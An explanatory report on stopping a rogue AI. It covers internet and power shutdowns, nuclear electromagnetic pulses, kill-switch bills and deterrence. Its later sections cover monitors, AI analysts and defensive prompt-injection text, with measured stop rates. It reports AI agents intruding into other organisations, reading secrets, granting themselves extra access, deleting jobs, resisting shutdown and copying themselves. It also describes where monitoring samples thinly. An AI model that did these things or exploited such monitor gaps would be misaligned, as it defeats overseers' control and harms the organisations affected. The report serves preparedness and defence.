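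Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but they argue that regulating dangerous systems after deployment would require far more intrusive measures and might not work at all. They think a rogue AI confined to data centres would be relatively easy to shut down. They are unsure whether it is technically possible to shut down one that has spread widely across personal computers, and they suggest studying several approaches, including switching off parts of the electricity grid.

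## Cutting the internet or destroying electronics as a last resort

If copies of an AI have spread too widely to find them all, a government could try to disable something every copy needs, such as the internet, electricity or working electronics. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examines whether the United States could do this. He considers only the most extreme incidents, in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and officials have concluded that it will probably soon cause a catastrophe that threatens both human well-being and the survival of the US government. He also assumes that the United States acts alone and at short notice, because there is no time to begin negotiating with other countries.

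Vermeer considers an AI that might be able to keep running without human maintenance. If society broke down, an AI that relied on human engineers for electricity and spare parts would be harmed along with people. This one might not be, so any measure against it has to harm the AI more than it harms people.

He examines an internet shutdown, nuclear explosions in space that destroy electronics, and AI tools that would fight the rogue AI. He considers the AI tools more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative.

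### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and to keep existing copies from working together. It would be hard to do because nobody runs the internet as a whole. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks whose owners have agreed to carry one another's traffic, and it can keep working when parts of it fail.

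Routing determines the path data takes between these networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on. A small group of very large networks carries traffic between the others, and if they all stopped at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, a routing error caused a massive Facebook outage in 2021, but Facebook cut off only its own services. To cut off everyone this way, the US government would need to control nearly all the largest networks at once, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably based abroad. If it controlled only the American ones, it might isolate the United States while copies of the AI kept spreading elsewhere. Monitoring systems would also detect the disruption and might reverse it automatically, and a very capable AI might set up new routes through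 smaller networks.

The domain name system is the internet's directory. It turns the names people type into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the directory. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the more tractable target. However, each root server is a group of machines, and there are nearly 2,000 of these machines around the world. Even if they all stopped, it would take about a day for most lookups to fail, because many other computers keep copies of the directory. If the AI doubles its own copies daily, it would have twice as many by then.

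The AI may not need the directory. Names exist because people find numbers hard to remember, but a program can store the numbers directly. A list of a million addresses takes up only about four megabytes. Shutting down the directory would keep most people from using the internet but might make little difference to the AI.

Physical disconnection would be harder to get around. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks plug into one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables, which carry almost all traffic between continents. Disconnecting the exchange points alone would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, with the agreement of nearly every country. Satellites, companies' private links and many connections within each country would still work. He concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet in time to be useful.

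A partial disconnection is more realistic, because a few exchange points carry a disproportionate share of traffic. It would slow the internet without stopping it. Gruetzemacher agrees that a partial shutdown can be useful, though he expects the AI would probably keep spreading.

Slowing the network would do more to stop the AI from spreading than to stop existing copies from coordinating, because a model is much larger than the instructions copies might send each other. The largest model in Palisade's replication study takes up about 119 gigabytes. Copying it would take about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second, and more than a day at a hundredth of that speed. Even at the slower speed, a one-megabyte file of instructions would arrive in under a second.

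### Destroying electronics with nuclear explosions

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, a brief, powerful burst of radio energy. The pulse causes voltage surges in wires and can ruin the electronics attached to them. In a 1962 test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Vox reports that the pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away. The purpose of using such a pulse against a rogue AI would be to destroy the hardware it runs on. Vermeer considers this option because few other measures would let one country cause so much disruption worldwide so quickly.

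Nobody knows how well it would work. At full strength, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could permanently damage small components. Inside a windowless building with metal walls, the pulse is about a tenth as strong, so the same wire would pick up about 50 volts. The walls of large data centres may give similar protection. Many modern devices can also withstand static electricity, which would help them survive the pulse, but how much it would help is hard to predict. Vermeer thinks the only way to find out would probably be to set off a pulse. The power grid is more exposed because its long lines pick up more energy, so an attack might cut off electricity to the AI's computers but leave them intact.

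Destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses would also take many weapons. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse exceeds three quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. At that strength, covering the contiguous United States, which is roughly eight million square kilometres, would take about 80 explosions, within Vermeer's estimate of 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150, and covering all of the world's land would take about 1,500. Fewer would be needed if a weaker pulse could destroy the electronics. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

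Other countries might respond with their own nuclear weapons. The explosions would cripple these countries' infrastructure, and Vermeer points out that, without prior communication and a credible signal of US intentions, the attack would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike. He thinks even partner countries might retaliate. The United States could warn other countries first, but they might not believe the warning. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, American participants debated whether China was behind attacks that AI agents had carried out. Chinese officials could also suspect that the United States was using the rogue AI as a pretext for an attack.

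The risk of retaliation can outweigh the benefit even when the AI threatens everyone. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of destroying civilisation if nobody stops it. A pulse attack has a 30% chance of stopping it, but also a 10% chance of starting an equally destructive nuclear war. The attack would reduce the danger from the AI to 14%, but the added risk of war would raise the overall chance of destruction to 22.6%. Under these assumptions, the attack helps only if the AI's chance of destroying civilisation is above about 27%, even before counting deaths from the loss of electricity. Vermeer thinks a worldwide pulse attack is extremely unlikely to meet all the conditions for success.

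### Harm to the AI and harm to people

Cutting the internet contains an AI but doesn't remove it, so people still have to find and delete the copies without using the internet themselves. An electromagnetic pulse may destroy some copies, but others may survive in shielded machines or be restored from backups. People would then have to keep fighting without the computers, communications and power supplies that the pulse destroyed.

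A shutdown can still be worthwhile if it slows the copies more than it slows the responders. Suppose copies would double daily if nobody removed any, and responders work fast enough to halve a fixed number of copies in five days. The number of copies then doubles about every 30 hours. If a shutdown stops all copying, the number falls, even if losing the internet makes the responders three times slower. But if the shutdown is incomplete and copies would still double every ten days without removals, the slower responders can't keep up, and the number doubles about every 30 days. That is much slower growth, but the number is still rising, and everyone else is without a working internet.

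The harm to people could be enormous. Vermeer notes that industrial control systems, banks, traffic control and military operations all depend on the internet. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, warns that even a few days without digital infrastructure could badly disrupt supply chains. A widespread shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure would probably interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

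The damage grows every day as supplies run out, while a dormant copy of the AI loses nothing by waiting. If officials were unsure whether every copy was gone, they could leave the networks off indefinitely or replace the equipment before reconnecting anything. Gruetzemacher doubts they would do either unless the AI had already brought humanity close to ruin.

A good target is therefore something that the AI needs more than people do, which makes the internet's directory a poor one. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide, roughly from least to most damaging to shut down: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electricity. This order is a reason to start with the data centres, provided that officials know which ones to shut down.

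### Cutting power to particular places

Vermeer leaves local measures out of his analysis because he is looking for options with worldwide reach. But he thinks that if officials know where the AI is running, cutting power to a region or a group of data centres would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. It would do less damage and would be much less likely to provoke a nuclear attack.

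Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examine how a power shutdown would work in the United States. They think it would be most wanted against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. Even then, they call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop", partly because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Finding the hardware could also be difficult, and they conclude that officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough.

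Backup power can make a regional blackout hurt people more than the AI. Suppose a data centre has enough fuel for 48 hours. If the authorities black out the region for 24 hours, the AI runs throughout, while homes lose their heating almost immediately. A three-day blackout would stop the AI only on the third day, after residents had already gone two days without power.

Staff inside a data centre can shut it down without cutting off the rest of the region's electricity, and they can turn off its backup generators and batteries too. If the company refuses, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. A regional blackout makes more sense against copies of the AI on home computers, which rarely have backup power. But it would stop those copies only until the electricity came back, unless someone had deleted them or they had no way to restart.

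### Preparing in advance

Vermeer told Vox that if a malevolent AI spread around the world, "we have only bad options left to us." He considers an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction unlikely, but thinks loss of control is likely enough that governments should prepare. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with the conclusions of Vermeer's paper.

Vermeer assumes that the United States has to act suddenly and alone, and many of the options are bad for that reason. If countries planned together beforehand, they could coordinate local and national shutdowns, which would do less damage than one country trying to shut down everything. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) similarly recommends that countries coordinate more closely and that AI developers prepare rapid, flexible containment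 measures.

Governments and companies could also change the equipment so that the internet can be physically disconnected quickly, though Vermeer says this would require significant restructuring of its infrastructure. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) suggests installing mechanical circuit breakers that have no internet connection and would automatically cut the internet's power in an emergency. An AI couldn't disable such a breaker over the network. But something has to trip it, and a single false alarm could take hospitals and banks offline. A government that wanted to silence its citizens would also be tempted to use a built-in disconnect.

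In a forum comment on Vermeer's paper, voyantvoid wonders whether attaching long cables to AI chips would make an electromagnetic pulse more likely to destroy them. This might be cheaper and simpler than building chips that authorities can shut down. The cables could make the damage more predictable, but they would not reduce the risk of nuclear retaliation. They would also have to be attached to every chip, and anyone with that much access could probably install an off switch instead.

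Gruetzemacher also wants to make shutdowns easier to survive, because leaders who expect less harm from a shutdown are more likely to order one when it is needed. He prioritizes food, medicines and backup electricity. Suppose an AI might kill a billion people, and a shutdown would prevent half of those deaths but kill a million people itself. On average, the shutdown saves lives if the probability that the AI would otherwise kill those billion people is above 0.2%. If preparation reduces deaths from the shutdown to 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%. Few leaders would accept a million deaths to avert a 0.2% danger, so preparation may matter even more than it does in this calculation.

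Some preparations would also make it harder for the AI to undo a shutdown. Gruetzemacher suggests that restarting a power station after an emergency shutdown should require physical authorisation from two people. He also suggests that autonomous robots should stop working unless they regularly receive permission from systems that people control. The forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that infrastructure able to withstand a misaligned AI would also protect against one sent by a criminal or hostile state.

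Gruetzemacher thinks these preparations might deter an AI from trying to take control, because it would be less sure of succeeding. This could work only on an AI that weighs its chances before acting, and only if it believes that people would go through with a shutdown. At present it would have little reason to believe that, because people's options are bad and, as Vox observes, the AI can probably see that too.

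## Who may order a shutdown

A threat to shut down an AI is credible only if somebody has the authority to carry it out. Often several parties have authority over the same system. For example, a French hospital group might schedule operations with an agent that relies on an American developer's model, which runs in a cloud company's data centre in Ireland. If the agent starts cancelling operations because that shortens the waiting list, the hospital group can stop the agent, the cloud company can switch off the machines, and the developer can withdraw the model from all its customers. The French, Irish and American governments can each give orders to the organisations under their jurisdiction.

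### Who should hold the authority

The hospital group will probably notice the problem first, because its staff know which operations should be going ahead. It can cancel the agent's access to patient records in minutes without asking anyone. But if the fault is in the model, fifty other hospital groups may have the same problem, and this one can't stop it there.

The developer knows the model best and can stop it for everyone at once, at least on the machines it controls. It also has the most revenue to lose. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it has a strong reason to wait for better evidence while patients bear the risk. Outside auditors could correct for this, but they may depend on the developer for work. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of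 METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. An expert panel advising the state has suggested that officials, not the companies, could choose the auditors.

A cloud company can cut off a customer that refuses to act, in every country where it has data centres. It can see how busy its processors are but normally not what the model is doing, so it would probably have to rely on someone else's evidence. It also has conflicts of interest, because the developer may be one of its largest customers, and several cloud companies sell their own models and would gain if a rival's went offline.

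A government can force an unwilling company to shut down a model, and it loses no sales when the model stops. However, it usually knows the least about the system, and officials need time to gather evidence and consult lawyers. The American government could help the French hospitals by ordering the developer to withdraw its model, but it couldn't give that order to a Chinese developer. An official with this power might also use it against a model whose answers embarrass the government.

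Courts are independent of both companies and ministers. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in November 2026 to freeze work on the most advanced AI. A judge has to wait for someone to bring a case and then hear both sides, so courts are better suited to disputes about months of development than to emergencies.

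Sharing the authority can reduce mistakes. Suppose an official wrongly orders a shutdown in 5% of false alarms, and is unavailable or unwilling to order one in 20% of real emergencies. If five such officials hold the authority and any two can order a shutdown together, the chance of a wrongful shutdown falls to 2.3% and the chance of missing a real emergency falls to 0.7%. If all five had to agree, they would almost never order a wrongful shutdown, but they would fail to act in 67% of real emergencies. These figures assume that the five judge independently. If they all read the same misleading report, they will tend to make the same mistake.

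It seems sensible to let each party briefly pause whatever it controls, but require wider agreement before anyone stops a model everywhere or keeps it off for long.

### Bills in Congress

By late November 2026, the U.S. Congress had not passed any law letting an official order an AI shutdown in an emergency. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

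The bill would cover companies that run an AI system and offer it to others, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

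The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that at least one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
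- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the weights and the system's records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The Secretary would then have to check this, for example by inspecting the site. The check matters because a company can sincerely report a complete shutdown and be wrong, as OpenAI was in July.

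Under the bill, a company that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, about 15% of daily revenue for a developer that makes $50 billion a year. If shutting down would cost more than that, the company might prefer to pay the fine, although the government could also take it to court. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the bill would still rely on the companies' cooperation.

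It is doubtful whether the bill would have applied to most of the agents in the July intrusion, because they ran on an unreleased research model and the bill covers technology that a company offers to others and earns money from. OpenAI could also have argued that its agents were taking a structured test. The government could have replied that the test ended once the agents broke into another company, but the two sides might have spent days arguing about it. The bill lets the Secretary change which companies and systems it covers, which could close part of this gap.

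Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so in July OpenAI could have reported the attack on Hugging Face more than a week after it ended and still complied. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a separate bill from Moran would shorten the deadline to seven days, which is still too long for an emergency order to do much good.

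Other bills would give the authority to different people. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models but let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected because such an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because he thought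 it would cause further delay.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September, is meant to help organisations such as the French hospital group. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and runs it, and revoking its access at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these safeguards. The bill would make a network's owner better able to stop an agent without an order, but it would not give anyone the power to order a shutdown.

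The government has already restricted models without any of these laws. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, discusses a June 2026 directive that halted foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and considers it further evidence that the United States needs a more stable system of regulation. With a law, companies would at least know in advance who can give such an order and how to challenge it.

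### California

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut down all the copies they controlled. It would also have required cloud companies to have a way to cut off customers who were training or running such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, quotes his complaint that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems.

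Two years later, on 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that revived the idea. According to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026), the order told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible, but did not impose one. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm about AI.

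The agencies recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of humans losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the danger has passed. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it.

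The developer would still have the first chance to act. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* says that the state could step in only when the developer cannot or will not contain the system. This makes good use of the developer's knowledge, but officials need to find out quickly when it has failed, so the recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would have only 24 hours when a catastrophe was imminent, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language newspaper report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

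California does not yet have the power to order a shutdown. Governor Newsom's administration has drafted legislation that would grant it, and in late November he asked lawmakers to pass the bill within 30 days, before he leaves office.

### Britain and the European Union

In the United Kingdom, an attempt to add an AI shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill failed. However, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, which lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Ministers could probably use such regulations to order a data centre to switch off, but they would have to write them during the crisis, and nobody would have rehearsed carrying them out.

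The European Union's AI Act separates the ability to stop a system from the power to order a stop. Systems in its high-risk category, such as some used in medicine or hiring, must let a person halt them safely with a stop button or something similar, although this requirement does not apply yet. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but the Act does not explicitly require a kill switch for these models.

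Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of up to $1.5 billion would give the $50 billion developer a strong reason to comply. But the Act sets no emergency timetable. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market so, like the American bill, it might not cover a research model that escaped during a test.

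### Objections to a legal kill switch

A large AI system can't be turned off at a single point, as critics of these laws often point out, but a law can still require a company to know every place where its model runs and to have a working way of stopping it in each. That helps only while the model stays on machines the company controls, and Semafor says that a clever model may resist shutdown, copy itself elsewhere or disable the off switch.

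Models with openly published weights leave a larger gap. The California report acknowledges that a model already running on independent servers is difficult to disable. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that run models for others, so it could cover a cloud company that earned enough from hosting an open-weight model, but not a developer that published the weights and sold no access. An order could therefore make the largest hosts stop running the model, but it would not reach people who had downloaded the weights.

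A kill switch also gives attackers a target. A criminal who could trigger it could blackmail every business that relied on the model, and a misaligned AI might use the switch to turn off the monitor watching it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would send an order and each company would operate its own controls, so breaking into one government computer would not shut down every model. A forged order might still fool an engineer. Companies should confirm every order by calling a number they agreed on with the government beforehand.

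Shutting down a model would also stop the services that depend on it, and stopping a medical system could lead to deaths. The federal bill would require the Secretary to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. But an earlier version could have the same fault, and a backup helps only if someone has kept it ready.

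The danger of government misuse is harder to address. The federal bill sets no minimum harm for its trigger about unintended goals, and models often do things nobody intended, so a Secretary who wanted to silence a model could probably find an incident that qualified. The bill requires a report to Congress and allows an appeal to a federal court, but a company's request for reconsideration goes to the same Secretary and counts as refused if there is no response within five days. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that people need to know what evidence triggers a shutdown and who can act on it. A short time limit would also help. If an order lapsed after a week unless a judge extended it, the government could still act quickly but would need a judge's approval to keep a model off for longer.

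### When one state stops another's AI

A government has no legal authority over a rival country's AI project, but it may be able to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring states from trying to build an AI that would let them dominate the others, or that might escape everyone's control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. A state's rivals might begin by spying on such a project and secretly interfering with its training runs, then openly attack its computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centres.

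The idea depends on large data centres being hard to hide and easy to damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states keep a conflict from growing by stating in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and working towards inspections that would show when a project is harmless.

Deterrence of this kind has to be very reliable if the prize is large. Suppose a state values success at 100, the attempt costs 10, and rivals stop it with probability *s*. The attempt is worthwhile on average if

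(1 − *s*) × 100 > 10,

so rivals have to be more than 90% likely to stop the project before they deter it. If success is worth 1,000, they have to be more than 99% likely. They could also threaten to punish the attempt. A punishment that costs the state 100 whenever they stop the project would reduce the first figure from 90% to 45%, but carrying it out could start a war.

Critics, including Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), writing for RAND, doubt that such an arrangement would be stable. An attempt at dominance is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack, because no obvious line separates it from an ordinary training run. Some of the most important progress may come from better algorithms, which satellites can't see. Sabotage may also only delay a project if its staff and stored weights survive. Supporters can reply that frightened rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends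 it, so discussing the limits beforehand is better.

For the purpose of stopping a misaligned AI, I would weigh another cost most heavily.

 

States that fear sabotage have a reason to scatter and hide their computers. If an AI on those computers got out of control, fewer people would know where to find it. The state that owns the computers might also mistake an attack meant to stop the AI for the start of a war.

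### What a drill should test

A company could meet all its legal duties on paper and still fail to shut down a model in an emergency. California's recommendations would therefore require developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. Independent bodies would regularly test the shutdown procedures and check whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

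A drill should start outside working hours with an alarm that might be false, because finding someone who is willing and allowed to decide may take longer than the shutdown itself. The organisers can make the person in charge unreachable to see whether a deputy acts, and send a forged order to see whether anyone checks it. They should measure the time from the first alarm until the last copy of the AI stops, and record how much of that time people spent deciding.

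The drill also needs programs that resist shutdown. A misaligned model might recognise the drill and stop when told to, then resist later, so staff can plant harmless programs that ignore stop messages and restart when someone ends them. One could run on a forgotten server, and another could run a rarely used saved version of the model. The team passes only if it finds them all without being told how many there are.

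Customers and authorities should also take part. The French hospital group could spend a day scheduling operations without its agent, while the cloud company practises responding to an order from the Irish government. Someone playing the developer's chief executive should refuse to comply, so officials learn how long it takes to compel a company. Participants should also practise restarting the system, which includes agreeing on what evidence would show that restarting is safe and who decides.

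Passing a few drills is weak evidence that a real shutdown would work. A procedure that fails one time in five still has about a 7% chance of passing twelve monthly drills in a row. To be 95% confident that it fails less than one time in ten, a company would need 29 successful drills in a row. Drills are therefore more useful for finding faults than for proving that there are none, and a company will find more faults if it changes the conditions each time.

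## Kinds of AI used against another AI

Even a team that passes every drill can only respond at human speed, and Gruetzemacher points out that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. OpenAI's agents read a stored secret about every 21 seconds between the company's alarm on 19 July 2026 and its first steps to stop the test.

Responders also use AI because there is too much for people to read. In July, the agents on the main message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one a minute, a person would need about 146 eight-hour days to read them all.

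Skill matters too. In a September report on the misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) says attackers who use AI can work faster, with fewer resources, and across more of a target's systems. A company with two security staff can't quickly hire enough people to keep up, but it may be able to rent a model about as capable as the attackers'.

Countermeasure AIs differ mainly in how much they do by themselves. A monitor raises an alarm and leaves the response to others. An analyst reconstructs what an intruder did. Defensive text, placed in a website or file, makes a hostile agent stop when the agent reads it. A hunter-killer AI would search for a rogue AI and delete it, and digital vermin would copy themselves from machine to machine, using up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Companies already use monitors and analysts, and researchers have tested defensive text in laboratories.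 Hunter-killers and digital vermin are only ideas so far.

### Monitors

A monitor is usually a language model with instructions about what to look for. It receives a transcript of an agent's work, which contains the task, the agent's commands, the results and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. The monitor scores how suspicious the transcript is and raises an alarm if the score passes a limit. Some monitors check an action before it takes effect and can hold it back. Others read the transcript afterwards, so they can start an investigation but can't prevent the action.

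A monitor needs a record of everything the agent does, which normally only the operator has. The monitor can't see a copy of the agent running on someone else's machine.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company watched the coding agent that its employees use. For more than 90% of employees, a monitor checked at least a tenth of the agent's code changes and commands, and it raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Another model removed the common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Employees also approve some of the agent's commands before it runs them, but Anthropic considers this a weak check, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop paying attention.

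In an early test, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks. It also caught all 37 attack transcripts in one set from outside researchers, 98% of the 46 in another, and all five real transcripts that staff had altered to include an attack. The results from the smaller sets are less reliable, because a monitor that catches only 92% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching 37 out of 37, and one that catches 55% would have the same chance of catching five out of five. Anthropic tested the monitor without the model that filters its alarms. If that filter wrongly discarded 10% of the attacks the monitor flagged, the share caught in the largest set would fall from 91% to 82%.

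Axios reported a much lower result, with half of the simulated attacks never caught. That result is not among these figures and probably comes from a different test. Detection rates depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose, so neither result is strong evidence of how the monitor would do against a model that really was misaligned.

The share of traffic a monitor checks can matter more than its accuracy. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of that document, about 50 cases a week were reaching human reviewers by the summer. Anthropic's monitors checked all of some kinds of internal traffic but only a tiny fraction of others, and the cybersecurity incidents that helped raise the company's estimate of its risk happened in traffic it sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor that catches 91% of the attacks in the transcripts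 it checks would catch about one attack in 550, assuming each attack fills one transcript. In a separate incident, an agent that no monitor covered deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, which staff discovered because the jobs were missing.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that monitoring during the training of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found cases where the model gave itself more access when something blocked it.

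### Analysts

An AI analyst starts work after someone notices an intrusion. Staff give it the records from the affected machines. Several copies of a model can each read part of the records and list events such as logins and file transfers. Another copy then puts the events in order, connects those that share an account or address, and lists the machines to isolate and the credentials to replace. People check its claims against the original records before acting on them.

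The analyst needs records from every organisation the intruder passed through, and it must run on a model whose safeguards don't reject material about attacks. It doesn't need to be able to change anything on the affected machines, so its mistakes do harm only if people rely on its findings.

Analysts are already in use, and they are fast, as Hugging Face found in July. Anthropic used one on a larger scale the same month, to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. At ten minutes per transcript, one person working full time would have needed about twelve years. The search found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems without permission. But Anthropic later reported that the search had left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found this set in August while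 collecting files for METR, and its transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Closer reading would not have found that incident, because the search did not include its transcript.

Responders can estimate how much two AI analysts have missed by running them separately and comparing their lists, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. Suppose one analyst lists 30 stolen credentials, the other lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second analyst found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the stolen credentials, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 of them. The two lists together contain 36, so both analysts missed about four. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same things, which is likely when they run on the same model or start from the same incomplete set of files.

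### Text that makes an agent stop

An agent built on a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and the model doesn't reliably tell the two apart. The agent can therefore obey a sentence on a web page as if its user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and criminals use it to hijack agents. A defender can use the same weakness to stop a hostile agent.

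The defender needs access only to its own website or servers. It doesn't have to know who runs the agent, where the agent runs or which model it uses. That would suit a company in the position of Hugging Face, which spent days not knowing whose agents had broken in.

The idea of planting text to disrupt a hacking agent dates from at least 2024. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) put defensive text in the line a server sends to identify itself, which an agent would read while looking for targets, though agents sometimes ignored such text. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) presented a system called Mantis, which sets up decoys such as fake file servers with apparent weaknesses. When an agent attacks a decoy, the reply includes misleading instructions that a person viewing it would not see. Mantis mainly tries to disrupt the attack, so the agent may well keep running.

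Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measured whether text can make an agent stop altogether. They gave web agents 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal details or scanning a site for weaknesses, and placed a defensive text on the second page each agent opened. A text succeeded if the agent stopped as soon as it read it, before doing anything harmful. They also gave agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 250 harmless tasks to test how the texts affect legitimate visitors. Without any defensive text, these agents completed 79% of these tasks.

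| Defensive text | Malicious agents stopped, on average | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A text chosen by automated search | 47% | 22% |
| A handwritten order to stop | 46% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning citing real laws | 23% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised against another model | 4% | 48% |

The averages in the middle column exclude agents that had already refused the task on their own. Results also varied widely between models. Across all four texts, agents running on GPT-5.2 stopped 46% of the time, compared with 9% for those running on Google's Gemma 4. The highest single rate was 98%, for the automatically chosen text against an agent that ran on xAI's Grok 4.3 and could see images of the pages. Newer models have since replaced several of these models, and a text that works on one model may not work on its successor.

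Two further tests suggest why the text works. In one, a freely downloadable model without its safety training almost never stopped for the legal warning, but it stopped 36% of the time for the order and 39% for the automatically chosen text. Lee and colleagues think removing the safety training had changed how the model treats its user's requests but not how it treats text it finds on a page. In the other test, the agents had instructions to ignore any stop message on a page, and the order worked only 8% of the time and the automatically chosen text 16%.

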